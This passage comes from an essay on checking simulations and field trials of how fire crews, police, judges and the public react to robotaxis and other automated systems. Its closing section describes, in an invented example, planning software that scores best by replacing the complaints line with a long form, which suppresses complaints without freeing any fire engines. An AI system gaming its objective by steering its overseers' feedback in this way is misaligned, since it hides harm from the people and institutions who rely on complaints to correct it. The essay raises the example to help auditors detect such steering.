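Simulated drivers that follow hand-written rules tend to be too polite. Montali and colleagues describe those that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for keeping a gap to the car ahead, as overly accommodating. A robotaxi that merges smoothly in such a simulation may fail when real drivers refuse to let it in.

Local facts matter as much as the rules. In *Panel on Ethical Constraints on Validation, Verification, and Application of Simulation* (Tolk, Lane and colleagues, 2021), Wesley Wildman describes The Artificial University, a model that helped universities plan for COVID-19. It included class schedules, shared bathrooms, dining halls and commuting, which general epidemic models left out. A university could get the best results by entering its own confidential records, but the universities that most needed help were the least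 able to do this. Wildman suspected that many would use the generic public data that came with the model, and his team had no way to measure how much less accurate the results would be. A small city that borrows San Francisco's simulated fire department would face the same problem.

In the same panel, LeRon Shults describes a model of escalating violence between two religious groups. The team analysed 20,000 runs and found that the most common conditions for escalation matched those in two real conflicts, the thirty years of the Troubles in Northern Ireland and three days of riots in Gujarat. Shults says this gave the model some external validity, but that it "does not pretend to be predictive". The match supports the team's account of how such violence escalates, but a government could not use the model to forecast the effects of a new policing rule.

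### Road users learned from driving logs

Engineers can train a model to imitate recorded road users instead of writing rules. Waymo opened a public competition for such models in 2023, and Montali and colleagues describe the scoring. For each recorded scene, entrants submit 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers take nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. They group the values of each measurement into bands and calculate the share of simulated values in the same band as the recorded value. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds are in the same band as its recorded speed, its speed scores 0.25. The overall realism score is a weighted average in which collisions and road departures count double.

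An entrant who could copy the real future 32 times would score only 0.722, because the organisers pool the values from the whole eight seconds. Montali and colleagues treat this as the highest score achievable in practice. In 2023, simulated road users that moved at random scored 0.155, those that kept a constant speed scored 0.287, and the winning entry scored 0.645.

Scores have since risen and moved closer together. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for a rival, RLFTSim. These figures can exceed the old ceiling because the organisers have changed the weights and added a measure of red-light violations.

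A high score in the 2023 competition is of limited use to someone who wants to test a car, because it does not show how well the simulated road users would respond to unfamiliar driving software. The score compares simulated traffic with what happened around a recorded car that drove in one particular way, and entrants controlled the simulated test car themselves. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with software that entrants do not control.

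Some models even scored higher when their simulated road users reacted more slowly. One of Waymo's baselines scored 0.338 when its road users replanned ten times a second and 0.575 when they replanned twice a second. The second-best method, counting the winner's two versions as one, replanned only every two seconds. A driver who replans that rarely would have hit the braking car in the earlier example about as often as a recording would. The winner was the only entry trained in closed loop, where simulated road users have to deal with the consequences of their own earlier moves.

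A model that scores higher on realism can also drive less safely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks than the alternatives. Part of the difficulty is that logs contain few crashes. Some entrants in 2023 discarded simulated futures that contained collisions, which raised their scores but could also remove crashes that the test car had caused. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains its road users to maximise the realism score. This is a reasonable way to improve them, but the score is then no longer an independent check, so a tester needs some other comparison with real traffic.

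None of this captures how people change their habits over months. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), a paper on the foundations of autonomous systems, points out that people may keep further away from autonomous machines than from each other, or take more liberties with them. A simulation that imitates the logs perfectly will still miss such habits if the logs were recorded before people formed them.

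### Language models playing people

Driving logs don't record how a fire chief decides whether to complain to the mayor, but a language model can at least produce an answer. Researchers give it a description of a person and a situation, ask what that person would do, and pass the reply to the next simulated person. An early system of this kind, in *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), had two problems. The simulated people became more alike in long runs, and they could reproduce real events from the language model's training data.

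In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model was then given each transcript and asked to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and sometimes changed their answers. In the 2024 version, the simulated people matched the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own second answers did. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, cites that figure among its precedents.

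A revised version of the study, with a newer language model, makes the figure easier to judge. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and other survey answers matched participants' answers 72.8% of the time, or 92% as often as participants matched themselves. But giving everybody the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% as often. The interviews and surveys added real information about individuals, though much less than a reader might infer from a figure of 85% or 92%.

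For predicting reactions to a rule, the study's economic games are more relevant than its survey, because participants made choices with money at stake. The interviews and surveys did not help predict these choices. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone and 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. The simulated people stayed closer to the choice that earns the most money than real people did. In five social science experiments, the same simulations overstated treatment effects by a median factor of 4.9, although they mostly ranked the effects correctly by size.

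*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such comparisons. The largest covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. At those upper figures, a significant effect would be about as likely in the simulation whether or not people showed one. Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulated participants can help researchers choose which hypotheses to test, but that a good match in one setting does not justify using them in place of people in another.

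*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) found that 7 of the 21 papers it reviewed had no human data to compare their simulations with.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) shows how a simulation can get the total right for the wrong reasons. The study repeated a large human experiment using language models as the players. Hundreds of players on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or to defect, which paid more if the neighbours cooperated. The researchers tried nine models, which produced very different levels of cooperation, and kept the one closest to the human level. Its simulated players reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off.

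Individual simulated players behaved less like people. On a grid-shaped network, human players cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. If both distributions were bell-shaped, about 9% of people would cooperate in more than 60% of rounds, but almost no simulated player would. The simulated players also followed different rules. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random improved some of the totals but did not correct the rules. A company that wants to know how the boldest pedestrians will treat its cars needs the variety between people that this simulation lacked.

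### Language models playing institutions

*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict how AI policies affect companies, agencies and governments. It builds each institution's profile from dated public records, such as votes, lobbying and company filings, and compares the models' predictions with human-checked records of what happened.

Giving each institution its own agent made the predictions worse. A single model that read the whole policy and predicted in one pass whether it would help or harm each party scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate agents for each institution scored 0.65. Letting the agents read each other's positions and revise once did not help, and three rounds of messages raised the score only to 0.70. Training a smaller model on records of past effects did improve its predictions. Documented behaviour was also a more reliable guide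 than a detailed written description of the institution.

The agents' conversations can still be persuasive. In one run, the simulated Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership to supply computing power to an American research programme. Both companies did contribute, but as two of six firms making parallel commitments to the government, with no deal between them. In another set of runs, none of 77 coalitions included members from both the American and Chinese sides. When the researchers instructed the agents to form coalitions across the two sides, 37 of 72 coalitions did include both. The result depended on the wording of the instructions, so neither number is a finding about diplomacy.

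Predicting whether a policy would pass was harder to test fairly. Predictions based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. A model given only the bill scored 0.80, and one also given information about earlier events scored 0.89. A multi-agent version scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues discount that result as contaminated. To rule out memorized outcomes, they needed policies that had failed after the model's training ended, but they found only three. They have set aside 68 predictions to check after the current Congress adjourns in January 2027.

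### Four checks

Testers should first check whether each simulated person or office behaves plausibly on its own. *SimNet* (2021) tests simulated drivers by putting a stationary car in front of a moving one and counting the collisions. For an institution, testers can show someone who works there a few simulated decisions, including some made under unusual conditions. This check finds crude errors with little effort. But language models produce plausible text by design, so a convincing simulated fire chief is poor evidence that the simulation is accurate. Le and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg, which found that 15 of 35 studies had relied on plausibility alone.

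The next check is whether the whole simulation reproduces patterns that nobody used to build it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose their language model because it matched the overall level of cooperation, so that match proved little. The simulation did badly on two patterns they hadn't used to choose the model: the variety between players and the players' decision rules. A simulated dispatch office tuned to the average number of calls should also reproduce the busiest nights and the differences between districts.

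A simulation can pass both checks and still be useless for judging a new rule, because all the records come from the old one. Testers therefore need a past rule change. They tune the simulation only on records from before the change, simulate the change, and compare the prediction with what people did. This check is the most direct answer to the Lucas critique, but it is also the hardest to carry out, since a city may have changed the relevant rule once or never. If the simulation uses a language model, testers must also ask whether the model's training data described the outcome, as they would have to for Seattle's alarm policy.

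Finally, testers vary the assumptions and see how much the results change. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests the same driving software among four kinds of simulated road users, some rule-based and some learned. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lets testers adjust how much each simulated driver values safety or speed. Testers have to confirm that such settings work, because *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that simulated drivers set to be aggressive or cautious sometimes did not behave that way.

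When a simulation uses language models, its assumptions include the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey answers shifted when the prompt changed, according to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026). A safety argument should not rely on a conclusion that reverses when someone rewords the prompt.

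### A fire department under a new rule

A city is about to give its fire crews a manual override that lets them move a stalled robotaxi in one minute. The robotaxi company wants to know how many cars the crews will then move themselves. The numbers below are invented.

Last year, 100 stalled cars a month blocked fire crews. A crew could push the car aside with wheeled jacks, which took six minutes, or call the company and wait for its staff to free the car. Crews moved 30 cars a month and left the other 70 to the company. The simulated fire department reproduces this split by having a crew move each car with probability 0.3. It predicts that crews will again move 30 cars a month next year.

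A fire captain watches several runs and finds nothing odd, since real crews also sometimes push the car and sometimes ring. She might have objected to a run in which pushing took an hour and crews still did it 30% of the time, but nobody showed her one. The testers then tune the simulation on data from January to September and use it to predict the rest of the year. The prediction is accurate because pushing a car took six minutes in every month.

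The testers can find the error by checking the simulation against the past rule change. Two years earlier, the department had issued the wheeled jacks, which cut the time to move a car from ten minutes to six. Crews moved 14 cars in 100 before the jacks arrived and 30 in 100 afterward. When the testers tune the simulation on the records from before the jacks, the probability of moving a car becomes 0.14, so the simulation predicts 14 cars in 100 afterward too. The simulated crews could not react to the jacks because their rule doesn't include the time a job takes.

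The team writes a new rule, in which a crew moves the car itself whenever the company would take longer than the crew. If the older records show that the company took five minutes on average, with a probability of e^(−t/5) of taking longer than t minutes, then the probability that a crew moves the car is e^(−10/5) = 0.14 before the jacks, when the crew needs ten minutes, and e^(−6/5) = 0.30 afterwards, when it needs six. These results match both years. With the one-minute override, the probability rises to e^(−1/5) = 0.82, so crews would move 82 cars a month instead of 30.

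But the city's new rules also oblige the company to answer calls faster, and nobody knows how quickly it will then free its cars.

| Average time the company takes | Cars moved by crews, original rule | Cars moved by crews, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 | 82 |
| 3 minutes | 30 | 72 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 37 |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 14 |

The original simulation's results look stable in this check because that simulation doesn't use the assumption the testers are varying. Anyone who ran only this check, without testing the simulation against the past rule change, would have become more confident in the wrong answer. With the new rule, the results range from 14 to 82, which is too wide for planning but better reflects the uncertainty.

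The new rule has passed only one historical test, and it assumes that crews care only about time. They might leave every car to the company on principle, or their union might tell them to. A simulation will not include those responses unless somebody asks the crews what they would do and adds their answers to the model.

### Uses of a simulation that cannot forecast

The company can still use the revised simulation to work backwards from a limit. If the fire department will accept moving half of the stalled cars, the company has to free a car in about 1.4 minutes on average, since e^(−1/1.4) is about 0.5. Engineers can treat that figure as a provisional requirement and measure the average time to free a car once the override is in use.

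Simulations are also good at finding failure scenarios. In one run, a crew might start using the override just as remote staff tell the car to drive on. Engineers can reproduce this failure on a closed track and fix it, however rare it is, as long as a real crew could do what the simulated crew did.

A simulation can be useful even when it is wrong, because its mistakes can prompt experts to correct it. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with emergency planners at one institution, who looked for results that could justify a change in training, staffing, messaging or infrastructure. When the simulated people behaved wrongly, the planners explained why, which revealed practical knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a fire captain might object that no crew would wait five minutes beside a burning building, and that correction would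 improve the model and probably the requirements too.

A company should not use such a simulation to claim that a failure is rare, because how often an event occurs in the runs depends on invented or outdated behaviour. A million runs without a collision do not show that a car is safe among people who react in ways the simulation leaves out. If a simulated fire chief approves of the override, the company still needs to ask the real one.

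Researchers can correct some of these errors with a sample of real people. Hullman and colleagues favour this approach, called statistical calibration, when the result has to count as evidence. Suppose 72% of 1,000 simulated firefighters say they would use the override. The researchers also ask 50 real firefighters, and 40% say yes, compared with 70% of the simulated versions of those 50. The simulation overstates the answer by 30 points, so the simplest correction subtracts 30 points from 72%, giving 42%. The method works for large groups but not for a single fire chief. It also corrects only what the researchers measured, which here is what firefighters say they would do before any of them has used the override.

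## Measuring real reactions in trials and staged release

Firefighters who say in a survey that they would use a manual override may behave differently when a stalled robotaxi is blocking their engine. In a trial, researchers give some of them the override and record what they do. Researchers usually assign each person or car at random to one of two groups and compare the groups. This works for most medicines, but it can fail badly when the people or cars affect one another.

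### When one car's treatment affects another

In the invented blackout used earlier, robotaxis send 120 requests a minute to remote staff who can handle 80, and after 15 minutes a car waits 7.5 minutes for an answer. Suppose the company writes software that halves the number of requests each car sends, and installs it on a random half of the fleet. In the next blackout, the cars without the update send 60 requests a minute and the updated cars send 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after 15 minutes a car waits 150 / 80, or about 1.9 minutes. All the cars share one queue, so the updated cars wait as long as the others. An analyst who compares the two halves will conclude that the software does not reduce waiting times. If the company had updated every car, the fleet would have sent 60 requests a minute and hardly any car would have waited.

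A trial can also overstate an effect. Suppose police have time for 50 of the 100 alarm calls they receive each day, and an alarm company adds video to a random half of its alarms. The police answer all 50 calls with video and none of the others, so video seems to raise the response rate from 0% to 100%. If every alarm had video, the police would still answer only 50 calls a day.

Statisticians call this problem interference. Randomizing units individually measures the effect of treating everyone only if each unit's result depends on its own treatment alone. The updated cars also benefited the comparison group, while the benefit of alarms with video came at that group's expense.

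### Districts, weeks and staggered starts

Researchers can reduce interference by randomising whole groups whose members interact mostly with each other. A city with ten fire districts could enable the override in five, chosen at random, and compare how often crews in the two sets of districts move stalled cars themselves. Some interference would remain because crews cross district boundaries for large fires.

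Grouping also makes the data less informative. Incidents in one district resemble each other, since the same captain gives the orders and the same narrow streets cause the trouble. If n is the total number of incidents, m the number in each district, and ρ the correlation between incidents in the same district, the data carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent incidents. With 200 incidents in each of ten districts and a correlation of 0.05, that is 2,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 183. If crews move roughly 30% of stalled cars, 2,000 independent incidents would measure the override's effect to within about 4 percentage points. The district trial measures it to within about 13 at best.

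Running the trial for longer barely helps. With 400 incidents per district, the effective sample size rises only from 183 to 191, and it can't exceed 200 however many incidents are recorded. Twenty districts with 200 incidents each would give 365. With very few districts, it is also hard to rule out chance. There are only 20 ways to choose three districts out of six, so even the most extreme result, counting both directions, would turn up by chance one time in ten.

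Alternatively, the whole city can have the override in some weeks and not in others, in random order. This works well for measuring effects on the remote assistance queue, which clears within an hour or so and doesn't affect the following week. It works poorly for measuring habits, because crews who have learned to rely on the override will try to use it in the weeks when it is off, and crews may never learn to rely on it if it keeps disappearing. Researchers can leave a gap between periods and discard the data from it, but this helps only if people forget quickly.

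A city that intends to give every district the override can stagger the start, with two randomly chosen districts joining every three months. After seven months, some crews will have had the override for seven months, some for four, some for one, and the rest not at all. Comparing these crews on the same dates separates the effect of experience from the effect of the season. However, the group without the override shrinks as districts join, until no crews are left in it.

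All three designs fail if the fire chief responds with a single order for the whole city. Every district then changes at once, including those without the override, so the measured difference between districts with and without it is near zero. To measure the chief's reaction, researchers would have to randomise cities rather than districts, and few companies operate in enough cities to do that.

### The cost of gaming a rule

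A trial of one rule measures only the response to that rule. To compare untried rules, a designer needs to know how difficult each way of gaming a rule is, which strategic classification assumes is known. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this difficulty in Kenya by paying people to game rules.

Kenyan lenders offer loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app that paid rewards instead of making loans, and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who could keep it on their phones for about 16 weeks. After recording how participants normally used their phones, they offered randomly chosen participants money to change one behaviour for a week, for instance 3 shillings for each text message sent in the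 evening. They drew the rate at random from six values, two of them penalties, and capped a week's payment at 1,000 shillings, according to the appendix to the latest version of their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

In their model, changing a behaviour by Δ actions a week costs a person ½cΔ². If a rule pays β for each action, the person continues until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at

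Δ = β / c.

The 2020 estimates of c, measured in US cents, were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.591 for calls made. A payment of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but fewer than two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. High earners sent fewer texts, so a standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each one. A participant who knew the rule would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule took the measured costs into account and cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which on its own would be expected to reduce texting by only about three texts a week. This rule is slightly less accurate when people behave as usual, but it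 loses less accuracy when they change their behavior in response to it.

Some participants saw the formula and others did not. Across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity, the typical error of the standard rules was $4.00 when the formula was secret and $4.93 when it was published, an increase of 23%. The robust rules had a typical error of $3.80 when secret and $4.31 when published. The error of the published robust rules was 13% lower than that of the published standard rules and only 8% higher than that of the secret standard rules.

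These comparisons rest on a few hundred participant-weeks, and two of the three rules were inaccurate to begin with. On people outside the data used to fit them, the three-variable rules explained under 2% of the variation in income and under 1% in intelligence. The estimated costs of gaming are more useful because they draw on thousands of participant-weeks and do not depend on whether phone use predicts income.

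The researchers also tried to speed up learning. They held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, then discussed these with every participant at enrolment, because people might otherwise have discovered them only after the experiment. A robotaxi company could similarly ask a few experienced fire captains to find the quickest ways to get its staff to respond, and teach these to all the crews in a trial. The trial would then come closer to measuring what crews will do in their third year.

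Asking people to predict reactions is cheaper than measuring reactions with real payments, but less reliable. In the 2020 version, 177 people, ranging from PhDs to online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond. The costs implied by their predictions were too low, though they correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs. In the 2026 appendix, answers to hypothetical questions put the cost of sending texts about a hundred times too high. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that an income rule built on those answers would still have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement under a published formula. For the intelligence rule, the answers brought no improvement.

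The experiment provides a way to estimate how individuals game a published rule, and it supports the general claim that a designer can plan for such gaming. It does not estimate the cost of an institution's main options, such as closing a channel or changing an ordinance, and researchers cannot pay a fire department a different random amount each week.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges' reactions are closer to an institution's, because judges work under statutes, heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial can consult a score that predicts the person's behavior.

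*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses nine facts about age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then recommends cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return. Court employees calculated the scores for every case, but gave them to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. They did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

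The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards, but an average can hide opposite reactions. The judge may have become more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky, though Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a slightly updated version of these data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the scores and 75.5% with them. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups. The scores may have changed who had to pay bail without much changing how many people did.

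Whether the decisions improved is harder to establish. Count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then misses court, or requires cash from someone who would have appeared without it. Nobody can observe what people in the cash group would have done on a signature bond. But randomisation makes the total share of people who would have appeared about equal in the two groups, so it drops out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They need only the people released on signature bonds, and compare

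(released and missed court − released and appeared) / all cases.

From the published counts, this is (218 − 487) / 943 = −28.5% without the scores and (221 − 484) / 948 = −27.7% with them. The difference between these figures equals the difference between the error rates, although neither figure is itself an error rate. Wrong decisions were about 0.8 percentage points more common with the scores, give or take roughly 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The trial can rule out a large improvement in court attendance, but not a modest one.

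Interference is possible here too, because the same judge handled odd and even cases. The judge could have learned from the printouts which facts most affect the scores, and applied this to people without a printout. That would make the scores look less influential than they were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the early analysis looked at only one judge. It distributes the Dane County cases among simulated judges to examine how such biases would affect the trial's estimate. Randomising judges instead of cases would avoid much of the problem, but a county has far fewer judges than cases. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a later trial of the same tool in Utah, where researchers recorded all the information available to judges. In Dane County, researchers lacked some of what lawyers said at the hearing.

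Evidence from Kentucky suggests that reactions to a system can fade. In 2011, the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines more than a million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but pretrial releases rose only a little, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Over time, judges drifted back to their earlier habits. Because the law applied statewide, Stevenson had no randomised comparison group, and other events could explain part of the pattern. Still, a study that ended soon after the law took effect would have reported a larger change than the one that lasted.

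A tool can have a small average effect even when individual judges use it actively, and interviews suggest why. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in four large American criminal courts invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions when caseloads, the law and public opinion put conflicting pressures on them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, likewise argue that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

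### From advice to autonomy

A robotaxi company can learn almost nothing from the size of these effects. A fire crew cannot ignore a car stopped in front of its engine the way the judge in Dane County often ignored the printout. Judges in Kentucky could also return to their old habits, but a fire department cannot return to streets without robotaxis. It may grow more irritated with each incident, as the Seattle police probably did.

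The findings on selective use carry over better. Professionals use a new system for their own purposes, and a robotaxi's makers should expect police to do the same with an override. The findings on timing are a reason not to treat the first year's behaviour as permanent, since it may later change in either direction.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had decided every case, though it actually decided none. They did this by calculating the best and worst results consistent with the data. The recommendations tended to do worse than the judge, mainly by demanding cash from people who would have behaved well. But the calculation assumes that everyone else would act as they did before. If a formula decided cases, lawyers would stop preparing arguments for a judge, and prosecutors might choose charges with the formula in mind. The estimate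 therefore applies only to when the tool first takes over, before people adapt to it.

### Counting miles without a death

For driverless cars, developers mostly rely on accumulated driving instead of randomised trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show that such cars kill no more people than human drivers do, at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). A rate is ruled out with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which requires

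m = 3.0 / λ, or about 275 million miles without a single death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

The calculation treats every mile as evidence about the same rate. Suppose a fleet completes its 275 million miles without a death, but pedestrians began stepping out in front of its cars after the first 235 million. Only the last 40 million miles describe the streets as they are now, and they support a bound of

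3.0 / 40 million = 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles,

almost seven times the human rate. The cars have not necessarily become more dangerous. The company simply no longer has evidence that they are as safe as human drivers. Even cars that killed 5 people per 100 million miles would have a 14% chance of covering those 40 million without a death.

Miles driven before pedestrians changed their habits are still partly useful as evidence. Those habits hardly matter on motorways, so a company can argue that its older motorway record still counts. The argument needs a recorded assumption about where behaviour changed and evidence of when it changed, and few companies measure pedestrians' habits closely enough to supply either. Major software updates also raise the question of whether older miles still count, because the car was running different software when it drove them.

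### Crash rates and the harms they omit

Less serious crashes are more frequent than deaths, so researchers can compare them much sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers work for Waymo, and their result depends on how they estimated the human crash rate, since people report minor crashes less reliably than Waymo does. Serious injuries are harder to overlook, though, and a reduction this large would not disappear even if the estimated human rate were off by a fair amount.

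A crash rate covers only harms that happen in crashes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. The investigation documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly drove into construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews or entered flooded streets. Waymo's staff also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep.

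Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. CNN's collection of incidents cannot refute this, because it has no denominator and depends on who complains. But incidents per ride may not be the right measure either. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, the patient is not a passenger and the delay is not a crash, so the harm may appear only in a hospital's records. For the fire department, the relevant figure is minutes lost per month in each district, which can rise as the fleet grows even while incidents per ride fall.

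A company can therefore have an excellent crash record while the city is losing patience with it. To see this, regulators would need data on near misses, blocked crews and police call-outs as well as crash rates. According to Maxwell, Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near misses, but the bill failed to advance. California's new rules add hard braking to the data that companies must report, which meets part of this need.

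### Staged permits and licences

Regulators can also require staged release. Under the California rules of April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. The state's DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case.

Fifty thousand miles are far too few to estimate a death rate. If no car blocks an emergency crew in that distance, the same formula shows with 95% confidence only that blockages happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day each would reach the minimum in ten days. Ten days may be long enough to expose a faulty sensor, but a fire department will hardly have noticed the cars by then, let alone changed its procedures. A permit stage meant to reveal reactions would need a minimum duration and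 a minimum number of cars per district as well as a minimum mileage. It should also require figures from the fire department's own records.

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, propose licences that permit more as evidence accumulates in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They compare this with a driving licence, which allows some vehicles and purposes but not others. Each licence would name the missions, surroundings and way of operating for which the developer has provided enough evidence. A reconnaissance drone might first receive a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later licences could add strong winds or obstacles, but not both, and the developer would need further evidence before the drone could fly in general conditions. Systems that keep learning would need periodic recertification,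 so testing might never end. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, add that testers would have to predict how later learning might change the system's behaviour.

A city could apply the idea by licensing robotaxis first for two districts in the daytime, then for nights or large public events, and finally for large events at night. But a fleet's growth changes how a fire department treats it, whereas licensing a drone does not change the wind it flies in. The licence should therefore specify the number of cars, since success with 50 is weak evidence for 500. The fleet should also be recertified when the institution changes, such as when it adopts a new dispatch procedure, even if the software has not changed. Tate and colleagues describe a framework but do not test it. They acknowledge that they cannot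 say in advance how to approach every step or how hard the remaining work will be.

In 2024 NIST, the American standards institute, began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tries to include ordinary use in the testing of AI applications. It combines checks of what a model can do, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field tests in which people use it much as they would in daily life. The pilot used applications built on language models, with modest tasks such as planning meals or discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. Such field tests can show how individual users respond during a session, but they do not measure institutional reactions, because they do not follow a court or a fire department through months of use.

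### Reactions that arrive after the trial

Seattle changed its alarm rules three times in twenty years. If those changes had come at random, a one-year trial would have had a 14% chance of including one. The real chance would be lower, since a small trial would not provoke a change. A developer should therefore expect to see no rule change during a trial, whether or not the police will eventually stop coming.

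People may also behave differently because they know a trial will end. A fire chief might tolerate stalled cars for six months but not permanently. The company is likely to answer calls promptly while the city is deciding on its permit, and may later have the same staff cover five more cities. Both behaviors make the trial look better than permanent service would be.

Some of this is avoidable. Researchers can leave two districts without the override for a year after the trial officially ends, so that a comparison group still exists when habits settle. The city can treat each large expansion of the fleet as a new trial, with its own measurements and the option to reverse it. Before the trial starts, the company can ask the fire chief how many blocked engines a month would make the department change its policy, and who would decide. If the chief answers 20 and the trial produces 2 with 50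 cars, the limit would be about 500 cars, assuming blockages rise in proportion to the fleet. Queues can make that assumption false, so the company should stop well short of 500 and measure again.

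## Checking that the system does not steer the institutions it models

If a fire chief says she will tolerate 20 blocked fire engines a month, a robotaxi company can stay below her limit either by blocking fewer engines or by making sure she hears about fewer of them. Planning software that contains a model of the fire department can find both options, and it will select whichever scores better.

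Software anticipates a reaction when it predicts that crews will complain about a blocked street. It accommodates the reaction when it keeps cars away from that street. It steers the department when it picks an action because changing how crews react will improve its score. The alarm service that learned to say "intruder" in every call was steering the police, and its accurate model of them made that easier.

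### A plan that discourages complaints

In an invented example, a robotaxi company's software chooses among four plans for dealing with stalled cars. It loses one point for each complaint from a fire crew and one point for every $1,000 the plan costs.

| Plan | Crews blocked per month | Share who complain | Complaints | Cost in $1,000s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0 | −40 |
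| Recovery drivers near every fire station | 10 | 40% | 4 | 30 | −34 |
| Long online form in place of the complaints phone line | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2 | −12 |
| Manual override for crews | 40 | 10% | 4 | 10 | −14 |

The form gets the best score, even though it frees no fire engines. The recovery drivers remove nearly all of the problem but score much worse. An auditor who compared the software's forecast with the outcome would find the forecast correct, because ten complaints would arrive.

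Raising the penalty for complaints does not reliably help. At ten points per complaint, the recovery drivers would score better than this form. But a form so long that only 3% of crews finished it would score better than the drivers at any penalty, because it would lead to three complaints instead of four and cost less.

### Incentives that appear during training

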